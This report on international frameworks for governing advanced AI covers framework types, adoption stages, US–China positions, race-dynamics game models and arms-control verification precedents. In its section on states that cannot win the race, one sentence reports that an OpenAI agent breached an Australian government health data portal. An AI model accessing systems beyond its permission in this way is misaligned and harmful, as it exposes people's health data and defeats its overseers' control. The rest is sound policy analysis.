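# International frameworks for governing advanced AI, and what makes governments adopt them

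## What these frameworks ask of governments, and what it means to adopt one

An international framework for governing advanced AI is a set of commitments that states make to one another about the most capable general-purpose AI systems, current and future, which many sources call "frontier AI". The commitments can be set out in a declaration, a technical standard, an institution's charter or a treaty. An early and prominent proposal came in spring 2023, when three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested a body for superintelligence modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. (Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea. Within a year, according to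 the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded, and many analysts expected several overlapping ones instead.

Several states already regulate AI at home. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects the reasons researchers give for making international agreements as well. Harm from an AI system spreads beyond the country that allowed it. A government that restrains its own developers has to worry that rivals will not restrain theirs, which pushes everyone towards neglecting safety. AI hardware also passes through a global supply chain, so a government will probably need other countries' help to check whether they are complying with an agreement. Competition makes agreements more useful but also harder to reach. The Carnegie Endowment warned that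 major powers and leading companies have strong incentives to resist rules while they pursue the technology's rewards.

The conduct of a few states matters most, because only a handful of countries develop the most advanced systems and chips. Private companies build most of the systems, among them OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and Mistral in France. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ranks the United States and China as the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026) also describes them as the world's two leading AI powers in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. They are less equal in chips. Washington decides which advanced American chips China may buy, and in November 2026 the best on offer was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier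 product. Bessent said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but he was defending the export limits at the time, so his estimate deserves some caution.

### Five types, from a hotline to a halt

*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions and 59 precedents from other fields, 35 of them often cited and 24 rarely. It sorts them by the institution's purpose. A government deciding whether to join will care at least as much about what it would have to do, so this section groups the proposals into five types by what they require of governments, starting with the least demanding.

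1. Shared information and incident channels. Governments exchange what they know and warn each other when something goes wrong. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
2. Shared standards and testing. Governments agree on how to measure risk, and each decides for itself what to do about the results. In November 2026 the signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models.
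3. Licensing or certification with consequences. Somebody decides whether a model, a company or a country meets the standard, and failure has a price. Robert Trager and colleagues, whose plan Maas and Villalobos describe, would have an international organisation certify each country's oversight of AI and would put trade barriers in front of countries without a certificate.
4. A jointly run project. States pool money, researchers and computing power in one laboratory. Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence has proposed a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory.
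5. Caps or a halt. States forbid development above some line. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, one of those that Scholefield and colleagues review, would prohibit any model whose training takes more than 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

The largest step between these types is probably the one to licensing. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends a common risk scale, with the international scale for nuclear events as its precedent. Governments would then share a measure of how serious a problem is, but each would decide how to respond. Under a licensing scheme, a government may have to stop a domestic company, or lose trade, because of a judgment it did not make alone.

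Where joint projects fall in this order depends on whether they would have a monopoly. A laboratory that works alongside private ones requires money and some scarce researchers from its members. Andrea Miotti's proposed Multilateral AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility. A global moratorium would bar everyone else from training runs above a certain size, so the proposal amounts to a halt with one exception.

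Many proposals combine types. Bilge's treaty would reserve models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations for a joint laboratory and ban everything above the higher line. The ban would start at two and a half times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which treats a general-purpose model as a possible source of systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer, once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend sits at the licensing level. Developers above a threshold of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, would undergo audits. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models, called security institutes in some countries) could pause a project whose risks were unacceptable.

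The table below roughly maps the seven functions in Maas and Villalobos's review onto the five types. The precedents and proposals, but not the last column, are taken from their review.

| Function of the institution | Precedent | Proposal for AI | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Commission on Frontier AI | Shared information |
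| Political consensus and norms | G7, OECD | International AI Organisation as a forum for discussion and standard-setting | Shared standards |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Certification of countries' oversight | Shared standards or licensing |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | International AI Safety Agency that approves large training runs | Licensing or caps |
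| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board | Incident channels |
| Joint research | CERN | CERN for AI | Joint project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative | None |

Distribution of benefits does not fit naturally among the five because it is mostly something governments receive. It is partly meant as a reason to join one of the others.

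Maas and Villalobos's count of 49 understates the range because it leaves out proposals that need no new institution, such as applying existing international law to AI, widening a UN agency's mandate, or letting one large jurisdiction's rules spill over to other countries. They point out that states have lately tended to extend old arrangements rather than found new bodies, and that plans based on decades-old organisations may underestimate how much has changed. The count also makes the range look better developed than it is, since they found most of the proposals vague about the features an institution would need in order to work.

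### From endorsement to compliance

Governments adopt a framework in stages, and news reports tend to cover the early ones. A government endorses a text when its leaders publicly support it. It signs when an authorised representative puts the state's name to a particular agreement. If the agreement is a treaty that requires ratification, signing alone does not make its terms binding. The state must also ratify the treaty, which is the domestic act of accepting it as law between states. The government then legislates, because a treaty usually reaches companies only through a national statute or regulation. Finally, it must continue to comply, even when compliance is inconvenient.

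Few frameworks pass through every stage. After signing a political declaration, a government can move straight to complying with it or do nothing further. The World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes, reached the signing stage on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The number of signatories does not show how many countries will ratify the agreement or fund the organisation.

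The US–China incident channel shows how far apart the first and last stages can be, even for a modest commitment. The two governments announced it on 26 September 2026. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the channel was still not operating on 16 November and that the two sides were mostly relying on direct contact between senior officials. They could have done much the same without an agreement. Seven weeks of delay is not a breach, and the channel may yet open. But the delay occurred even though such a channel requires neither side to give up any chips or models, and both leaders had already endorsed it in public.

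A framework's adoptability is how likely the states that matter are to take it through all of its stages in time for it to work.

### Four ways in which frameworks differ

Two frameworks of the same type can still be very different bargains. Four dimensions capture most of the difference.

A framework's depth is how much it changes what a state would have done without it, and its wording is a poor guide to that. According to Bessent's account in The Straits Times, President Trump and President Xi agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. If neither army intended to hand such decisions to a machine, the agreement changes little. Outsiders do not know what the two armies intended.

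Participation means both how many states join and which ones. The Chinese-backed organisation has 29 signatories and the incident channel has only two parties, but those two are the leading AI powers. A framework's scope also affects who joins. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) recommends a core track on advanced AI for the countries and companies that can build it. It argues that a wider agenda would bring many more technology companies into the talks, along with disputes over issues such as social media regulation.

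An agreement has legal force if it creates obligations under international law, as a treaty does and a political declaration does not. Legal force is different from depth, since a treaty can in principle ask less of its parties than a voluntary pledge. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment expected that treaties would be impossible to negotiate and ratify for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so progress would begin with non-binding texts. Maas and Villalobos add that US policy has been shifting towards non-binding agreements in general, though they also cite research in which non-binding norms influenced what states did.

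Verification is how parties check that the others keep their commitments. In its weakest form, each party reports on itself. Stronger forms add monitoring by national regulators, and the strongest send inspectors into large data centres. The Paris Call falls towards the weak end. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promise to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, and signatories agree to publish the results that are not sensitive. These measures check companies, so they would not help one government find out whether another was hiding a project of its own.

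### Two meanings of "feasible"

Calling a framework feasible can mean that governments would accept it now, or that it would work if they did. Writers on arms control distinguish between the two. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to identify specific military uses of AI where a limit is both mutually desirable and technically feasible, with verifiability counted as part of technical feasibility.

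A framework can be acceptable to its signatories without being workable. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised mechanisms for shutting their models down, and that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks a means of enforcement. The report appeared a day after the signing, before anyone could have kept or broken a promise, so the objection is a judgment on the wording alone. It is still a reasonable worry about any text that a large and mixed group can sign in one afternoon.

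Some proposals may be too difficult for governments to agree on. Drexel and Depp, two critics whom Maas and Villalobos cite, argue that even if IAEA-style inspections could work technically for AI, states would find such intrusive oversight prohibitively difficult to negotiate. Daniel Dewey, who suggested an international project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development, conceded that this might be politically intractable.

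Several of the more demanding proposals need technical tools that governments do not yet have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that plans for a chip treaty, an international AI agency and a global "pause button" for compute all depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form fit for the purpose, including chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run stayed within the rules. Without these tools, governments that signed such a treaty would have no good way to enforce it. Licensing has a similar weakness, because it needs tests that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. The UK's AI security institute wrote in 2024 that its evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

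The two senses also affect each other. A government that cannot check on its rivals has less reason to accept limits on itself, so better verification can make a framework more acceptable as well as more workable. Diplomats who drop inspections to win more signatures, however, make the framework less workable.

The terms governments will accept also change over time, sometimes slowly. The IAEA, founded in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997, through a further protocol. Maas and Villalobos doubt that a forty-year build-up would be fast enough for advanced AI.

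## What a government gains and gives up by joining

A government that limits advanced AI gives something up even if every other state does the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China, and acknowledges what members would lose. They would go without useful AI capabilities, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets. In return, each member would get its rivals' restraint and a smaller chance of a disaster that would harm everyone. Scher and colleagues accept the trade because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thinks the danger is slight would expect to lose much more than it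 gained.

### A worked example with two states

A small example shows how large the danger must be before restraint pays. Its numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anything.

Two states each choose whether to race or to restrain themselves. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 40. The winner of a race gets 100 and the loser gets −20. A state that races alone is certain to win. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so its average payoff is 40, before counting the risk of catastrophe. Racing can cause a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 1,000. The probability of that is r if both race and s if only one does.

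| What the two states do | Payoff to state A | r = 5%, s = 3% | r = 10%, s = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A races, B restrains | 100 − 1,000s | 70 | 20 |
| A restrains, B races | −20 − 1,000s | −50 | −100 |
| Both race | 40 − 1,000r | −10 | −60 |

At the lower risk, racing is A's better choice whatever B does. If B shows restraint, A gets 70 from racing and 40 from restraint. If B races, A gets −10 from racing and −50 from restraint. B reasons the same way, so both race, and each gets −10 instead of the 40 it would get if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments therefore have good reason to sign an agreement, but also to break it once it is signed.

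The higher risk produces an assurance game, in which each state prefers to restrain itself if the other does too. If B restrains itself, A gets 40 from restraint and only 20 from racing. If B races, A does better by racing too (−60 against −100). Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability p, A's expected payoff is 40p − 100(1 − p) from restraint and 20p − 60(1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better only when p is above two-thirds.

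The switch between the two games happens when racing alone has the same payoff as joint restraint, which is when 100 − 1,000s = 40, or s = 6%.

Both states have to be above that line. Suppose A believes the higher figures and B the lower ones. B will race whatever A does, and if A knows what B believes, its best reply is to race too. The agreement fails even though A would have kept to it and both would have preferred joint restraint to a race. To prevent this, something has to change B's calculation. That might be new evidence of danger, or a penalty or reward worth more than 30 to B (the gap between 70 and 40), although a penalty requires that others can detect cheating.

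### What moves the threshold

The 6% is the winner's prize minus the value of joint restraint, divided by the loss from a catastrophe. Much of the argument over whether states would restrain themselves is about the size of one of these three quantities.

Supporters of racing value winning very highly. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task, to let whoever builds it first dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present this view as a prisoner's dilemma and then dispute its assumptions. They doubt that winning would bring complete domination. If victory were worth 70 instead of 100, the threshold in the example would fall to 3%.

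The benefits a state would forgo make restraint less attractive. Advanced AI might speed up economic growth and cure diseases, and a state that expects this will value restraint at less than 40. If it values restraint at 10, it will keep racing until s reaches 9%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also report an argument that safety research needs powerful systems to study, in which case a pause would improve safety less than it appears to. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would leave today's safe applications in use, which would reduce the forgone benefits but not eliminate them.

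So far each state has cared only about its own result. Military rivals also care about who comes out ahead, which international relations scholars call a concern for relative gains. Suppose each state subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, leaving out the catastrophe because it harms both. Joint restraint is then worth 20, and winning a race alone is worth 110, since half of the rival's loss now counts as a gain. The threshold for s rises from 6% to 9%, so with s at 8% the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither state has changed its mind about the danger.

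Two papers disagree on whether the prospect of a larger catastrophe deters states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which the key variable is the cost of losing control, and finds that a moratorium serves each state's interest once that cost is high enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a disaster that hits both sides deters neither, because the harm cancels out of the decision.

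The example suggests that each argument applies to a different kind of rival. If B will race anyway and A's choice doesn't affect the risk (r = s), A is 60 better off racing, however terrible the catastrophe. If B is willing to restrain itself, A's restraint removes the danger, and the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. Between these cases, if a second racer adds more than six percentage points to the risk, A does better to hold back even while B races.

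Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a much more detailed model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities outrun that knowledge. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning on its own) of the main type the paper studies. At middling risk, both racing and holding to a safe pace are equilibria, and at high risk, only holding to a safe pace is. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make restraint easier to sustain. The model concerns profit-seeking companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

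### Leaders and followers

Real rivals rarely have even odds. Suppose the leader would win four times out of five if both raced. Racing would be worth 76 to the leader and 4 to the follower, before counting the risk, r. The leader prefers joint restraint to a joint race only if r is above 3.6%, while the follower prefers it even if r is zero. However, a freeze can also preserve the ranking. If the leader expects to stay ahead under the agreement, restraint is worth more than 40 to the leader and less than 40 to the follower.

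The follower may also be more tempted to cheat. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. In what they call "subversion", the leader is far enough ahead to pause, but the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The two are most likely to race each other when they are almost level. Uncertainty about who would win widens the range in which pausing is rational for both, because neither can count on victory. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless concede that the room for a moratorium currently seems limited.

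The United States' lead over China in AI seems small enough that China may be tempted to try to catch up and the United States may worry that it will. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In November 2026, President Trump put the gap at about a year, according to Arab 48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom VOA quoted in October, said China remained close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

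### How much safety racers give up

The two-state example treats racing as all or nothing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many precautions a racer will drop to go faster. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level q between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus q, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is called "enmity". Enmity is similar to relative gains, since it measures how bad a rival's success would be.

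When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers q by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth q × e, so the expected gain is qeε/μ. Lowering q also makes disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway. It wins one race in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when q = μ/(en), which makes the probability of disaster 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

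When two teams compete with full enmity (e = 1) and μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is 1, the probability of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero, but with five teams at that lower enmity it rises to 60%. A higher μ always helps, because teams then gain less by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues are more optimistic than the two-state example in one respect. In the example, winning rather than losing is worth 120 and a disaster means a loss of 1,000, so enmity on their scale is only about 0.12. Two teams with so little enmity would take full precautions at μ = 1, because a careful team in their model still has a chance of winning. In the example, a state that holds back against a racing rival is sure to lose. It therefore matters whether safety measures slow a country down a little or leave it no chance of winning.

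The model's most surprising result is that disaster can become more likely when all teams know every team's capability. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the probability rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead cuts precautions to protect it. This would be a problem for any framework built on openness, but the result probably doesn't apply to real frameworks, because each team in the model makes a single choice and cannot react to what the others do.

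States watch each other for years, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which each firm can see when its rival has stopped and respond. Stopping is safer when a firm knows its rival will notice, but if detection is too slow, neither firm may ever stop. The outcome also depends on trust, defined as each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not the kind that races regardless. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes, while at middling trust both may stop at once or race to ruin. Faster detection can do harm at middling trust, because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, hiding internal capabilities from rivals also makes restraint harder to sustain. For states that can respond to each other, these models are probably a better guide than the one-off race.

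### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The US government has described AI as a race for some time. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. In 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

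Trump softened his tone after the midterm elections in November, but his priorities stayed the same. He told CBS that he did not mind guardrails, so long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). He said that losing the technology to China would mean "an unbelievable disadvantage". When the interviewer mentioned that industry leaders speak of a 10% chance of destroying humanity, Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was less real than people claimed (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

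In the example's terms, Trump assumes a large prize, a small risk and a rival who will race whatever happens. Anyone who accepts all three should race. A head of government's public statements are also bargaining positions and may not reflect what officials privately believe. But a framework that depends on American restraint would have to change at least one of those assumptions.

Beijing also rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). MixNews' *Китай не поддержал идею замедлить развитие искусственного интеллекта* (2026), citing NBC News, reported the ministry's view that countries should not hold back technological progress and should work together on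 its risks.

China's objection is partly about being behind the United States. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out that Amodei had also argued that the United States should keep its lead and tighten export controls on AI technology. A Chinese official could easily see that as a request to slow down and stay second. The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. A Chinese government might still accept limits that did not lock it into second place, but its rejection of this proposal does not show whether it would.

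China does have guardrails on AI, contrary to Trump's claim. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* reports that China builds AI oversight into its cybersecurity law and enforces strict rules at home, but is unwilling to accept outside limits on development. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, citing Bloomberg, reports that China's cyberspace regulator has updated a safety framework that warns of AI advancing beyond human control. Chinese officials therefore recognise the danger on paper, but neither document includes their estimate of its probability, which in the example determines whether they restrain development or race.

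### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Americans who argue for developing AI quickly often assume that China is trying to build superintelligence first. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, supported this claim by citing Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues use this as an example of the case against a pause. The roadmap is evidence of a large Chinese company's goals, but it is weaker evidence of the government's, because the government may welcome the investment without sharing the goal.

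Trump says that Xi Jinping is very interested in "super intelligence", but by that Trump means AI in general.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that they did not think a race to AGI was under way. By their strict definition, a country is racing only if its main purpose in AI development is to reach AGI before others do, so heavy spending on AI is not enough. Their judgment is more than a year old, and competition has become more open since then. According to Mint, the Chinese government has presented AI chiefly as a tool for economic growth and global power, and executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown on safety grounds. This is consistent with a country that wants to advance quickly, whether or not its goal is superintelligence.

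No public evidence settles whether China mainly wants more productive factories or superintelligence, and the answer affects which frameworks it might join. A ban on superintelligence that left ordinary AI alone would take little from a government that mainly wanted productive factories, but it would deny a government seeking superintelligence its main goal. American beliefs about China also affect whether the two countries race. In the assurance game, a state needs to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same, so if Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is racing, it may start a race itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

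### States that cannot win the race

Most governments have no realistic chance of building the most advanced AI first, so they don't give up a chance of winning by supporting limits. They still share the risks. VOA reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, although Australia had no part in building the agent. If the example included a third state that always got the loser's −20 when the other two raced, joint restraint by those two would leave the third state better off at any level of risk, provided that it shared in the benefits.

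That proviso matters a lot to middle powers, meaning countries with some wealth and technical skill but no leading AI developer, or only a small one. Many rely on American chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a licensing rule for advanced chips that covers data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and is meant to stop Chinese companies from using such chips from abroad, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. For a government that depends on American chips, a guaranteed supply may be worth more than any safety clause, but a framework that let the leading powers decide who gets chips could make that dependence permanent.

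The European Union has a different interest. Lautier complains that the duties in its AI Act put European companies at a disadvantage. The EU would give up little by accepting similarly strict common rules, and its competitors would then bear the same burden.

Poorer states worry more about being left out. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and has offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. He has also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, as an alternative to expensive Western systems. These offers serve China's bid for influence, but they also promise access to AI, which a halt does not provide. A country with few doctors or teachers could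 lose a good deal if a cap on development delayed cheap and capable AI, and it would have had little say in where the cap was set.

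## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

A government that limits its own AI development will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. Inspectors could provide that proof, but they may also learn much that the inspected government wants to keep secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk is the main obstacle to limiting weapons by agreement. For example, inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack it.

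Inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating is not worthwhile. They must also leave the inspected state secure, because an inspecting state that learned too much might abandon the agreement to exploit what it knew. Coe and Vaynman call the tension between these requirements the transparency–security trade-off. When it is severe, any inspection strong enough to satisfy one side is too dangerous for the other, and no agreement is possible.

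Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why states reject arms control, because a state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect its forces. They therefore ask why states so rarely do this. Their evidence comes from three cases that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they might reveal weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the building of capital ships, the largest warships, which spies could track without anyone's permission. Most US–Soviet agreements in the Cold War likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

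These histories show that officials feared exposure, but they are weaker evidence that this fear prevented agreements. Earlier scholars thought domestic politics was the bigger obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks object largely because the proposed inspections are too weak to deter cheating. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that proving compliance without helping spies is a problem, but first examines why adversaries negotiate at all.

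The trade-off may be harsher for AI than for missiles. An inspector who learned how a company trains its best model, or copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), could give their own country much of the same advantage, whereas learning where a missile is doesn't provide the missile. Inspections would expose less if rivals had already stolen the secrets. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, but this is only a suspicion.

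### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state gains 60 by cheating undetected and loses 40 if caught. If the probability of detection is d, cheating is worth 60(1 − d) − 40d on average, or 60 − 100d. Cheating stops being worthwhile when d reaches 60%. In general, the required probability is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Raising the loss to 140 would lower it to 30%, while raising the gain to 160, with the original loss, would raise it to 80%. Governments that expect advanced AI to be decisive therefore need either very good inspections or very heavy penalties.

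The same calculation applies to the race between two states described earlier. At the lower level of risk, a state that broke an agreement alone would gain 30. If its rival noticed at once and raced too, the cheating state would end up 50 worse off than under the agreement, so the chance of detection would have to reach 37.5% to deter cheating. At the higher level of risk, a state gains nothing by cheating on a rival that complies, but inspections still help by giving each side enough confidence in the other to hold back.

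The 60-and-40 example can also include the inspected state's loss from exposed secrets. The agreement might be worth 50 to that state before subtracting this loss. The figures are again only illustrative.

| Type of inspection | Chance of detecting cheating | Cost of exposed secrets | Does it deter cheating? | Would the state accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying only | 35% | 0 | No | Yes |
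| Visits to declared sites | 65% | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Visits anywhere | 90% | 70 | Yes | No |

Only the middle option, visits to declared sites, works. If those visits exposed secrets worth 55, no option would work. Equipment that let inspectors see violations and little else could make the agreement workable again by reducing the value of the secrets exposed.

Inspectors also have to detect a violation before breakout, the point at which the cheating state has the forbidden capability and can no longer be stopped. If they have a 10% chance of noticing a violation each month, it takes nine months for their cumulative chance to pass 60%. If breakout takes six months, they have a 47% chance of noticing in time. If the other states also need two months to agree on a response, inspectors have only four months, and the chance falls to 34%.

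Coe and Vaynman's model includes this race against time. In each period, a cheating state pays a cost k and succeeds in arming with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. An agreement can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where S is what the agreement saves both sides compared with having none, G is what the cheat gains by being newly armed instead of punished, and δ is a discount for payoffs that arrive later. Set k at zero, ignore the discount, and let S be 50 and G be 200. If λ is 10%, detection has to reach 33%. If λ is 20%, it has to reach 75%. At 30%, even certain detection would not be enough, because the attempt succeeds too often before anyone can react. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Real ones might, and an agreement between two suspicious governments could collapse over an innocent anomaly.

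### Four precedents

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Each could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from a distance, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors. The Soviets, who regarded inspectors as spies, offered three. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty they signed that summer ended their tests in the atmosphere but left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks, and the two countries went on to conduct more than a thousand of these.

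The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases at short notice, watched crews destroy missiles, and kept a permanent post outside one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile. Inspectors could examine vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile as they left, but had no right to move freely around the factory, so they learned little about how the Soviets built the permitted one. The complete ban also made their work easier, because even one banned missile was a violation, so nobody had to count an arsenal.

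In negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States proposed inspections almost anywhere. It retreated in 1987, after the Soviets began to agree, partly because Soviet inspectors would have been able to enter American defence plants and intelligence sites. The more limited inspections that remained ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the treaty, and five years later the United States withdrew.

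Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have worked better for declared weapons than for hidden ones. Its inspectorate visits declared factories and stockpiles, where a host may cover sensitive equipment as long as it demonstrates compliance in some other way, an arrangement called managed access. By 2023 the members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. But the inspectorate's investigators concluded that Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site, though none did so in the first 25 years.

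The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would endanger commercial and defence secrets and still fail to catch cheats. By that argument, the draft met neither of Coe and Vaynman's requirements. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* attributes the long deadlock to the number of interested parties, the spread of research skills, and technology that has both civilian and military uses.

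The quantity of material needed probably also affects how easily compliance can be checked. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, whereas a laboratory can grow germs from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines. Advanced AI resembles both, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, but the finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

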